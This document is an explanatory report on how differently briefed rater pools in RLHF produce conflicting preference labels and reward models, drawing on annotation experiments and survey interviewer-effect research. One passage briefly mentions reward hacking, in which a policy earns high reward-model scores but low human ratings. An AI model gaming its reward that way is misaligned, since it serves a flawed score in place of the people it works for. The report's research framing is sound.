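# Inconsistent briefing of rater groups as a source of conflicting reward signals

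## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether a story is engaging or advice to a worried person is tactful. They pay people, known as raters, to compare responses, and train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons. The reward model gives any new response a numerical score, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly.

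Large projects often use more than one rater pool, each a group of raters who are recruited, briefed and managed together. The briefing is everything that guides raters' judgments, from written guidelines, examples and training sessions to feedback on earlier work and the wording of the question on the screen. It conveys a standard, a rule for ranking responses that may be unwritten. Two pools with different standards can rank the same two responses in opposite orders. Reward models fitted to each pool's choices then disagree, and a language model trained against both receives unintended conflicting signals.

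Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model to score higher on the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, and language models supply many of the comparisons that raters once made. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Companies still use human data and regard it as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are the reverse. Averaging over many raters reduces noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of a peculiar instruction, which shifts the judgments of everyone who receives it in the same direction.

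### From a choice to a score

A rater reads two responses to a question that Lambert uses to illustrate style, "How can I improve my sleep quality?", and picks one. The first response is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark room. The second has headings, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for daily habits, a rule to remember and a note on when to see a clinician.

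Projects differ in what else they ask of raters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that raters for Meta's chat models wrote their own prompts, chose between two responses and marked how strongly they preferred their choice, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, three to five raters independently judged each pair on a six-step scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The core of both datasets is the preference label, a record of which of two responses to the same prompt a rater chose. An ordinary reward model learns from this label alone, not from the rater's reasons or briefing. The label for the sleep question is therefore the same whether the rater thought the longer answer would help someone sleep or remembered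 a guideline that favours completeness.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number per response. To connect those numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B equal to the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

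Equal scores give each answer a probability of one half. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of raters choose answer A, and d is A's score minus the other answer's score, the average penalty for a wrong prediction is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)). This penalty is lowest when σ(d) = p, or d = ln(p / (1 − p)). If three raters in four choose the long answer about sleep, p = 0.75 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

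So a gap of 1.1 means that raters chose the long answer 75% of the time, and it doesn't separately measure how much better that answer is. If 95% of raters follow a firm rule about something trivial, the resulting gap is 2.9, while an important matter on which they split evenly produces no gap. A briefing can therefore widen a score gap just by getting raters to apply a convention uniformly. In practice, few pairs get more than a handful of labels, so the reward model has to estimate the gap from similar pairs, but the gap it learns still depends on how consistently raters choose. Some developers also use raters' statements of how strongly they prefer a response. Touvron and colleagues changed the training formula to require a wider gap where raters had marked a response as significantly better, so the way raters use the scale also affects the reward.

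The predicted choices depend only on the difference between the answers' scores. The long and short answers could score 1.1 and 0, or 101.1 and 100, and the predictions would be identical, because a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels out in the subtraction. A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero, and a 3 from one model may not mean the same as a 3 from another.

Raters are much less consistent than the formula suggests. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite two early projects: Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Wang's team also trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public labels, shuffling the order of the data each time. For roughly a quarter of the pairs, the models on average gave the higher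 score to the response that the rater had rejected. The team treats such labels as probably wrong, and found that reversing the most suspect ones improved a reward model's accuracy. However, either carelessness or a minority of raters faithfully applying a different standard would produce this pattern, and a vote among models trained on the pooled labels cannot distinguish between these causes.

### From a score to behaviour

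The language model in training is called the policy. At each step it receives a prompt and writes one or more responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This loop repeats with new prompts, and no rater takes part in it. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores to responses with headings and bullet points, the policy will tend to produce more of them, including in answers to questions that no rater saw.

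The reward model only approximates what people want, so optimizing a policy too hard against it goes wrong even when the raters are careful. Lambert describes a recurrent pattern in which the training score keeps climbing while the quality of the responses peaks and then falls. Developers usually guard against this by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the policy, subtract each response's log probability under the starting model from its log probability under the policy, and average the differences. The result is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the policy often produces text that the starting model would almost never have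 written. A coefficient sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given amount of movement.

According to Lambert, this penalty on how far the policy moves from the starting model is still the most popular restraint of its kind as of 2026. Touvron and colleagues found that it steadied training and reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores from the reward model but low ones from people. Wang and colleagues at Fudan add that it preserves variety in the responses and keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. However, the penalty cannot correct the direction in which the policy moves, because the starting model contains no information about which briefing was right. A quirk that raters picked up from their instructions therefore still reaches the policy, though in a weakened form.

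### Why there are several pools

Some of developers' aims conflict. For example, directions for making a bomb would help the person who asked for them but violate a safety guideline. Touvron and colleagues collected helpfulness and safety labels separately so that they could write specific guidelines for each, and they trained two reward models because it can be hard for a single model to perform well on both. Training still requires one number per response, so developers must combine the scores, for instance by averaging them or by using a rule for which model's score counts for which prompt.

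Expertise is another reason to use separate rater groups, since a rater who cannot program is a poor judge of code. For the NVIDIA dataset, Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for the science questions, work experience in software engineering for the programming questions, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited and managed the raters for the general, science and programming comparisons, and another company, Translated, did so for the multilingual ones.

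Commercial pressure also gives a developer with a deadline a motive to spread its orders among suppliers of raters. According to Lambert, these companies have more demand than they can meet, and buyers must book scarce specialists such as mathematicians weeks ahead. Developers also need fresh labels as the policy improves, because its responses change and a reward model fitted to last month's responses is less accurate on this month's. Touvron and colleagues therefore gathered labels in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of their chat model by RLHF.

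Two pools of raters can end up judging differently without anyone intending it. The buyer and the vendor agree on instructions for each purchase, which Lambert describes as intricate and full of corner cases. The vendor's staff then train the raters, check their work and answer their questions, and the buyer may see little of what the staff tell them. In a typical six-week contract, the first weeks go partly to calibration, as the two sides narrow down what they want. Labels from week six can therefore rest on a different understanding from labels from week one, and a team that keeps some of the early batches mixes the two. Touvron and colleagues noticed that example answers written by raters led to markedly different performance in the trained model depending on the vendor and platform, though this is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

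In the three subsets of the NVIDIA data that Scale AI managed, overall judgments cluster around "better", in one direction or the other. In the multilingual subset, which Translated managed, they cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues commissioned the labels but had to guess at how Scale AI had trained its raters. They suggest that it might "explicitly or implicitly" train them to give stronger judgments. Their other explanation is that the multilingual prompts came from an older and perhaps easier collection, on which the responses differed less in quality. The programming prompts came from the same collection and still drew strong judgments, which counts somewhat against this second explanation, though questions about code may be harder.

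Even deliberate instructions can have unintended effects. The NVIDIA team told the programming raters to consider whether code had enough comments and followed accepted style. Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model only on those raters' labels and tested it with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct responses with flawed ones. When the correct response was longer or more heavily formatted, the model picked it 94% of the time, the best result of any model they tested. When the flawed response had those advantages, accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than chance. The team attributes the high figure to the style instructions. If that is right, the instructions may also have contributed to the low figure, but we can't tell from the data because no comparable group of programmers worked without them.

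Disagreement between whole reward models is just as easy to find and just as hard to trace to a cause. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English labels and another on the multilingual labels. When both responses were short, each model chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When the team replaced the flawed response with a longer version, the English model's accuracy fell to 60% and the multilingual model's to 78%. Policies trained against the two models also diverged. Both started at 62 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, but one reached 87 and the other 70. The raters' briefings differed, but so did the vendors, the languages and many of the prompts, and each policy was trained on its own set of prompts. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or fall back on their own values. It is therefore unclear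 how much of the disagreement between two reward models comes from what their raters were told, and what the policy learns from that disagreement.

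## When two briefings are inconsistent, and how far briefings change labels

To measure how much disagreement briefings cause, we first have to distinguish it from disagreement with other causes. Two pools may also differ because some raters are careless, because the raters want different things from a language model, or because the developer deliberately gave the pools different jobs. Making the briefings match would be the wrong response in any of these cases.

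### What makes two briefings inconsistent

Two briefings are inconsistent on a pair of responses, A and B, if a rater who followed the first briefing perfectly would choose A, a rater who followed the second perfectly would choose B, and the developer wanted the same answer from both. Let s₁ be +1 if the first briefing's standard puts A above B, −1 if it puts B above A, and 0 if it leaves the choice open. Define s₂ the same way for the second briefing. If the developer wanted one answer, the briefings are inconsistent on every pair where s₁ × s₂ = −1. Their overall inconsistency is the share of such pairs out of all the pairs the pools judge. Two briefings can give opposite instructions about length, for example, and still agree on most pairs because both put accuracy first.

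However, developers see labels, and raters don't follow briefings perfectly. Suppose a share c of the raters in each pool follow their briefing and the rest choose A with probability q. A then wins c + (1 − c)q of the comparisons in the first pool and (1 − c)q in the second. The two rates differ by c, whatever the value of q. If 60% of raters comply and the rest split evenly, the first pool chooses A 80% of the time and the second 20%. A reward model fitted to the first pool's choices would score A about 1.4 above B, and one fitted to the second pool's choices would score A about 1.4 below B.

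If the second briefing gives no guidance on the pair, its raters choose A half the time and the difference shrinks to 30 percentage points. This is still a pool effect, a systematic difference in labels between pools judging the same items, but it arises because one briefing lacks guidance, not because the two contradict each other.

Two rater pools with identical briefings can still differ systematically if one contains more inattentive people. Random error, unlike a difference between briefings, averages out over many labels, but errors from carelessness are not always random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

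Differences of value are harder to separate from differences of interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Psychometricians would say that the question lacks measurement invariance, because it measures different things in different people. Asking each rater the same question twice won't reveal the problem, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. The distinction matters because a developer might respond to different values by training models that adapt to different users, but should respond to different interpretations by rewriting the question.

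One way to tell these causes apart is to imagine the two pools swapping briefings. If the preference for A follows the briefing, the briefing caused it, but if it stays with the same people, their values or backgrounds did. In practice, researchers learn this by assigning raters to briefings at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Neither method identifies a deliberate division of labour, because the labels would follow the briefing there too and only the developer's intention would be different.

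### Three cases

Suppose a developer wants one house style but tells one pool of raters to prefer thorough answers and another to prefer short ones. Both pools judge the short and long answers about sleep from the previous section. Raters who follow their briefings will choose opposite answers, and since the developer wanted one style, the briefings are inconsistent on this pair. They may still be consistent on the next pair if the longer response contains a serious error that both briefings tell raters to penalise more heavily than the wrong length.

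Suppose a helpfulness pool and a safety pool judge two responses to a question about the largest safe daily dose of a painkiller. One response gives a figure and lists the signs of an overdose, while the other only advises the user to ask a pharmacist. The helpfulness pool prefers the first response and the safety pool prefers the second. These labels conflict, but the briefings are still consistent if the developer wanted two separate opinions and has a plan for weighing them. Touvron and colleagues had such a plan when they trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

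This exemption covers only the questions that the developer meant to divide. If both pools must also judge whether the figure is correct, and their trainers have taught them different limits, the briefings are inconsistent about accuracy. The division of labour also becomes an inconsistency if a team later merges the two sets of labels as if both recorded overall quality, even though neither briefing has changed.

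In the third case, two trainers explain identical written guidelines with different examples. Comparing the documents would reveal no inconsistency, but the examples are part of the briefing and can convey different standards. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested something close to this. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark the parts of a film review that supported its verdict. All workers got the same written instruction with four worked examples, which marked only the few most telling words in one version and whole phrases in the other. Workers marked 36% of the words on average after seeing the first set and 45% after the second. On a second dataset, of common-sense questions, the figures were 33% and 38%.

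The effect is modest, and the task did not involve comparing responses. Still, the result shows that examples alone can shift labels in a predictable direction while the written rule stays the same. A developer who checks only that every vendor has the same document would miss this shift.

### What a rater's judgment is for

The definition assumes that the developer's intention determines the right answer. Whether it does depends on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play, and the same disagreement between rater pools means something different under each.

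In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to the many cases that the designers have no time to decide. His main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained by RLHF, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and assessed applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with the researchers' rankings. If two pools of raters in this role rank a pair differently, at least one has made an error by failing to reproduce the designers' view, and the designers may overrule either pool.

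Raters can also serve as evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. If two pools disagree about a fact, they cannot both be right, but the designers cannot assume that the pool agreeing with them is correct. Disagreement about a community's standards may be what the developer needs to record. Coyne places Anthropic's early work on helpfulness and harmlessness under the evidence model because the researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret those words as they saw fit.

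Under the authority model, raters have a say because they represent the public, like members of a small legislature. They can disagree without either side being mistaken, and a fair procedure has to settle their disagreements. Coyne argues that this authority depends on independence from the designers, so choosing raters who agree with the designers, or calibrating them with worked examples, undermines it. A difference between two representative pools is therefore not an error in itself, but it is a defect if their briefings produced it, because the developer would then mistake a trainer's opinion for the public's.

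Coyne recommends that developers choose the model separately for each quality they want to train. A company may decide the tone of its own product, so he assigns style mainly to extension. Pools with opposite rules about length are therefore an error, which the company can fix by choosing one rule. Whether a medication dose is correct is a factual question that calls for evidence, so when pools disagree, the sensible response is to find out which is right. Whether it is offensive to reproduce the swear words in a popular song depends on community standards. If pools in two countries disagree about that, a developer who forces them to agree may destroy the information it paid for.

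Many instructions don't tell raters which of these roles they have. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own understanding of the words. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, a dataset in which different raters have answered different questions. He hypothesizes that it may partly explain why raters so often disagree, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect the way raters approach the task.

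In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had made a similar distinction for labelled text in general. In descriptive annotation, a researcher surveys what people believe by encouraging raters to give their own views. In prescriptive annotation, the researcher writes one belief into the guidelines and asks raters to apply it, as a social media company does when it needs a model to enforce its content policy. Prescriptive annotation corresponds to Coyne's extension model, while descriptive annotation suits evidence about a community or the authority model. Röttger and colleagues argue that if researchers choose neither, their data represent no population's beliefs and follow no single rule.

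They also ran an experiment in which 60 raters, randomly assigned to three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to answer whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but with only a short definition. Average agreement was 94% in the prescriptive group, 74% in the descriptive group and 73% in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78, 0.20 and 0.15 respectively.

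The control group is the most informative about briefings. Its raters faced a prescriptive question, yet they agreed with each other no more than raters who gave personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts their raters disagreed about. Naming a criterion therefore left most of the decision to the raters. Detailed guidelines did get raters to apply a common rule, which suggests that compliance was high. If two pools received detailed guidelines with different rules, the same compliance would presumably make their labels diverge, but Röttger and colleagues did not test that.

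Even with a careful briefing, it can be hard to align raters' interpretations without also imposing taste. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reproduces the guidelines for 16 raters who compared pairs of research reports. Each rater first judged 20 practice pairs, had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of them, and then had to pass a discussion with the lead annotator. The stated aim was to align how raters understood four dimensions of quality, not to enforce one correct preference. But a rater who understood the dimensions perfectly and weighed them differently from the researchers could fail the practice test. The discussion, and the short reason that raters wrote for each choice in the main task, would give the researchers a better chance than the score alone of telling misunderstanding from taste.

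### How much small changes matter

The largest randomised experiment on this question changed only the screen layout and the order of the questions, which is a much smaller change than giving raters a different rule. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 raters in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, and randomly assigned them to five versions of the task. All the raters read a tutorial with the same definitions and examples. Each tweet received three labels per version, and the share of positive labels varied as follows.

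| Version | How raters answered | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for every tweet, then offensive language for every tweet | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for every tweet, then hate speech for every tweet | 59.0% | 31.8% |

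Raters in version D applied the hate speech label a quarter more often than those in version A, although both groups had read the same definition. Kern and colleagues also compared the versions tweet by tweet, using the most common of the three labels each tweet received in each version. For hate speech, agreement between versions ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since another three raters shown the same screen might have chosen differently.

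The team then trained a separate language model on each version's labels to predict them for new tweets. The models' predictions also differed, with agreement between 0.75 and 0.84 for hate speech and between 0.68 and 0.90 for offensive language. For hate speech, the models agreed with one another more than the raters' majority labels did, which would be expected if training smooths out some of the noise in individual labels. Some differences still remained, and for offensive language the model trained on version A disagreed most with the others, as version A's labels had.

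However, a model did not do best on test labels from the version it was trained on, though it should have if each version had taught raters a distinct standard. This suggests that the layouts changed how readily raters applied a label, or how carefully they worked, more than they changed raters' idea of hate speech. Kern and colleagues suspect that raters tired in the versions where they went through all their tweets a second time.

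This limits what the experiment implies for preference labels. Two pools that differ in how readily they call tweets hateful may still agree about which of two tweets is worse, because a uniform difference in strictness cancels out in a direct comparison. A briefing has to change how raters weigh one quality against another to reverse a ranking, and Kern's team did not try to do that. Their experiment shows how sensitive labels are to parts of a briefing that most developers would consider trivial, but not how often two different standards would produce opposite choices.

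### Longer instructions, examples and pictures

Large changes to instructions do not always have large effects. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 people outline surgical instruments in 14,040 images. Of the 864, 156 worked for four professional labelling companies and 708 were Mechanical Turk workers. They received a minimal text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. Compared with the minimal text, the longer text alone made no statistically significant difference to the number of severe errors (outlines that missed the instrument altogether) or to the accuracy of the other outlines. Yet most of the professionals had said in a survey that comprehensive descriptions improve their work.

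Adding pictures to the longer text cut severe errors by a median of 34% across the five providers. The improvement came mainly on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. It varied by provider, from 14% among the Mechanical Turk workers to 52% at one company. The same addition to a briefing can therefore change one pool's work much more than another's, so giving every pool the same materials doesn't guarantee that they will all apply the same standard.

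These results seem at first to conflict with Röttger's, where detailed written guidelines had a large effect, and with Chiang and Lee's, where examples did not improve agreement. In Chiang and Lee's test on film reviews, workers agreed most when given a precise rule, which was to mark a word if removing it would make the reader less confident of the reviewer's opinion. The rule did not have this advantage on the common-sense questions, where workers already agreed more.

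Raters needed different help in the two tasks. People disagree about what hate speech is, and a written rule can settle that. They mostly agree on what a surgical instrument is but may fail to recognise one in a dark image, where a picture helps more than another paragraph. The studies also measured different outcomes. Röttger's team measured agreement among raters, while Rädsch's team compared outlines with a reference. A plausible reading is that a briefing changes labels when it resolves a doubt that raters actually have, and that its length matters little.

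Examples may be a risky way to fill a gap in a briefing, because people can copy features that the writer never meant to recommend. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied the instructions for 14 collections of test questions that crowd workers had written for language models. On average, about 73% of the examples in the instructions and about 61% of the questions the workers then wrote shared a few obvious word patterns. In one collection, Quoref, 36% of the examples and almost 60% of the resulting questions asked for the name of a person or thing in nearly the same words.

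These patterns might suit the task, so Parmar and colleagues ran a small test in which ten graduate students wrote questions with and without seeing examples. For Quoref, the dominant pattern appeared in 32% of questions written with examples and 8% of those written without. For a task about the duration of events, 68% of questions used "how long" with examples and 38% without.

People have more room to imitate examples when writing questions than when choosing between two responses, so these figures probably overstate the effect on preference labels. They are more relevant to projects in which raters also write the prompts, as they did for Llama 2. If two vendors illustrate the task with different sample prompts, their raters may write different kinds of prompts and so judge responses to different kinds of requests. The resulting reward models could then disagree even if both groups of raters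 apply the same standard.

### Experiments on preferences

The closest experiment on preference labels comes from outside language modelling. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short paths that a delivery vehicle had taken across a grid. The vehicle loses a point or more for most moves, can pick up coins worth a point each, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. The researchers taught every participant this scoring system but varied the standard for comparing paths, which was either the total points scored along the path or the quality of the decisions, meaning how close the path came to the best possible play. The two standards can conflict because a path that collects a few coins may leave the vehicle further from its destination.

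This design handles the problem of values unusually well. All participants knew the same scoring system and were assigned to groups at random, so a systematic difference in labels must come from the instructions. In one experiment, the researchers trained ten people to compare points and ten to compare decisions, and gave another ten no special standard. The training included a worked example and practice with feedback. All three groups then judged the same pairs, and both trained groups followed their assigned standard significantly more closely than the untrained group did.

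Changing only the question on the screen had weaker effects. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them only slightly towards judging decisions, and the change was not statistically significant. People who saw the neutral question already tended to judge by decision quality, which left less room for a shift in that direction.

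Changing a question's wording can also have an unintended effect. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, so that a good decision could lead to a bad result. They then asked ten people which path they would prefer "to start with", hoping to focus them on where the vehicle ended up and the points it had scored. The wording did not significantly increase the use of that standard, but it did significantly increase the use of the decision-quality standard. A developer who rewords a question for one vendor could similarly create an inconsistency and be unable to predict its direction.

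Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also fitted a separate reward function to each group's labels and computed the behaviour each one would favour. Labels from people trained to judge decisions led to near-perfect driving more often than labels from people given no standard. Labels from people trained to count points led to comparatively poor driving, even though those raters had followed their instructions well. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in the method that infers rewards from that kind of label.

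The experiment therefore follows the effect of a randomly assigned briefing through to behaviour, but it had about ten people per group, used a task with a known correct answer, and did not combine the rewards. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for language models. People comparing two essays have no scoring system, so they might depend on their instructions more than the people who judged the drivers did, or less if they have firmer habits of their own.

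### How much existing disagreement could briefings explain?

Without such an experiment, the disagreements in existing preference data offer some indirect evidence. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs of responses) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs), in which several people had judged each pair. Setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The team read samples of these disagreements and sorted their apparent causes into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair.

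Underspecified tasks, meaning unclear user requests rather than unclear rater guidelines, accounted for 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as such a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Raters could reasonably prefer either, and a clearer request would have resolved the ambiguity.

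Length was a more common cause, contributing to 38% and 44% of disagreements. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model answered in 356 words and another in 53, and raters disagreed about which answer was better. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of disagreements, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes by raters.

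Their categories describe how the responses differed, though, not why raters chose as they did. A rater who picks the short answer about necklaces may like brevity, think the guidelines favour it, or have seen a trainer praise it. The taxonomy has no category for disagreements caused by the briefing, and the raters' choices alone could not have shown which disagreements belonged in one. The figure of roughly 20% for underspecified requests is therefore not an estimate of how much disagreement comes from underspecified briefings.

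Multiplying the rate of disagreement by the share of disagreements involving length gives a rough estimate of the pairs that a shared rule about length could address, about 15% of all pairs in MultiPref and 11% in HelpSteer2. A shared rule would settle fewer than that, because raters also disagreed about other things in many of these pairs. Opposite rules could affect more, because they could also make raters disagree on pairs where they would have agreed using their own judgment.

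## What research on survey interviewers shows about shared error

If a briefing skews a whole pool's judgments, each new label repeats part of the error in the earlier ones. Survey researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, because one interviewer usually questions many people. *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey* (Beullens and Loosveldt, 2016) traces recognition of the problem back to Rice, who noticed in 1929 that interviewers interpreted the situation of homeless people through their own frameworks.

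Answers collected by the same interviewer resemble each other more than they would by chance, which survey researchers call an interviewer effect. An interviewer can cause it by misreading a question, hinting at an answer when someone hesitates, or reacting more warmly to some replies than to others. *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews research on how interviewers affect almost every stage of a survey, from coverage of the population and recruitment to the processing of answers. Of these effects, the influence on the answers people give is the one relevant to raters.

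### How correlated answers lose information

The intra-interviewer correlation measures the size of the effect. It is the share of the total variation in answers to a question that lies between interviewers rather than among people who spoke to the same interviewer. A value of zero means that it made no difference who asked the question, and a value of one means that everybody who spoke to the same interviewer gave the same answer.

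Even a small correlation matters, because each answer shares an interviewer with many others. If interviewers conduct b interviews each on average and the correlation is ρ, the variance of the survey's average answer grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

The 1 stands for the variance that independent answers would have, and b − 1 is the number of other answers collected by the same interviewer. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, give the example of 50 interviews per interviewer and a correlation of 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the variance almost doubles and the standard error grows by about 40%. A survey of 1,000 people would then be about as precise as one with 505 independent answers.

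A rater pool is a much larger cluster than one interviewer's respondents. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 labels from one pool to estimate how often people prefer the longer of two responses, and the correlation between labels within the pool is 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, so the 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 99 independent ones.

If raters in general choose the longer response half the time, even a correlation of 0.01 means that a pool's own rate typically differs from 50% by about 5 percentage points. An estimate from 99 independent labels has a standard error of the same size.

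More labels from the same pool barely help. Collecting a million instead of 10,000 would raise the effective number only from 99.0 to 99.99, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here. The extra labels give a more precise estimate of the pool's own rate, including its 5-point error. Splitting the original 10,000 labels equally among ten pools would raise the effective number to about 910, since the pools' separate errors would partly cancel. This works only if the errors are independent, and ten pools taught by one trainer might behave much like a single pool.

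The calculation covers one overall average, but a reward model learns many things at once. It can still learn from a single pool's labels that working code is better than broken code if every briefing agrees on that. The harm is concentrated in the pairs where briefings differ, and there the correlation can be far higher than the average suggests. In the earlier example of two contradictory briefings that 60% of raters follow, the pools choose response A 80% and 20% of the time, so the correlation on that pair is 0.36. Suppose such pairs make up 15% of the data, roughly the share of MultiPref pairs that a rule about length might settle, and both pools split evenly on the rest. Their overall rates of choosing the longer response then differ by only 9 points, and the correlation falls to about 0.008, so a developer who calculated only the overall figure would see little cause for concern.

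### Variance and bias

*Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys* (Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes interviewer variance from interviewer bias. Variance arises when interviewers affect answers differently, and it makes the survey's average less precise. Bias arises when they all push answers the same way, which makes the average wrong. In one study the paper cites, respondents overstated their grades to interviewers. Hiring more interviewers would not have helped, because respondents would have exaggerated to them too.

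The difference shows up in the expected squared error of an average from k interviewers with b respondents each:

β² + V₁/k + V₂/(kb)

Here β is the bias that all the interviewers share, V₁ is the variance between interviewers, and V₂ is the variance among people who spoke to the same interviewer. Interviewing more people per interviewer shrinks only the V₂ term. Hiring more interviewers shrinks both the V₁ and V₂ terms, but neither step affects β.

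If every pool receives the same flawed briefing, the error biases all the resulting reward models in the same way, so they agree with one another but are all wrong. Errors from different briefings add variance between pools, which makes the reward models conflict. When a team trains one reward model per pool, each model learns from a single pool (k = 1), so that pool's peculiarities are not averaged out.

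According to Ackermann-Piek and colleagues, few studies have investigated interviewer bias because this usually requires comparison with a true value, which researchers rarely have. Developers have the same difficulty with qualities such as how engaging a story is. Conflict between pools is easier to notice because detecting it requires only two sets of labels.

### How large the correlations are, and for which questions

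Olson and colleagues put the correlation between answers collected by the same interviewer at 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with medians typically below 0.02. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues suggest that a correlation below 0.05 needs no action and that one above 0.10 deserves a closer look. They also recommend limiting each interviewer to 10 to 50 interviews, depending on experience and training. Their thresholds make sense for workloads of that size but would be dangerous for rater pools, because at a correlation of 0.05, 10,000 labels from one pool would be worth about 20 independent ones.

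Correlations can be much higher than these norms. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* describes a study in three Zambian border towns in which 16 carefully trained interviewers each questioned at least 60 women. On average, differences between interviewers accounted for a sixth of the variance in answers, and for almost a third on questions about psychological ill-health and violence. By the formula above, one interviewer's 60 interviews gave as much information on a typical question as five or six independent ones.

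*What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects*, by Stefkovics and Ligeti, is the broadest comparison of question types. They coded the characteristics of 1,004 questions from ten waves of the European Social Survey and used them to predict 31,270 correlations from 28 countries (about 29,000 in the version published in 2025). Interviewers had more influence on questions about attitudes and other non-factual matters, questions late in the interview, and questions where they showed respondents a card with the possible answers. Olson and colleagues describe a similar analysis of more than 100 measures in a US health survey, in which longer questions, harder wording and more complex topics were associated with larger interviewer effects.

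Asking which of two responses is better resembles the survey questions most vulnerable to interviewer effects, because the question is usually not factual and the rater may have to read several pages before answering. However, uniform strictness would add to the correlation in a survey but not in direct comparisons.

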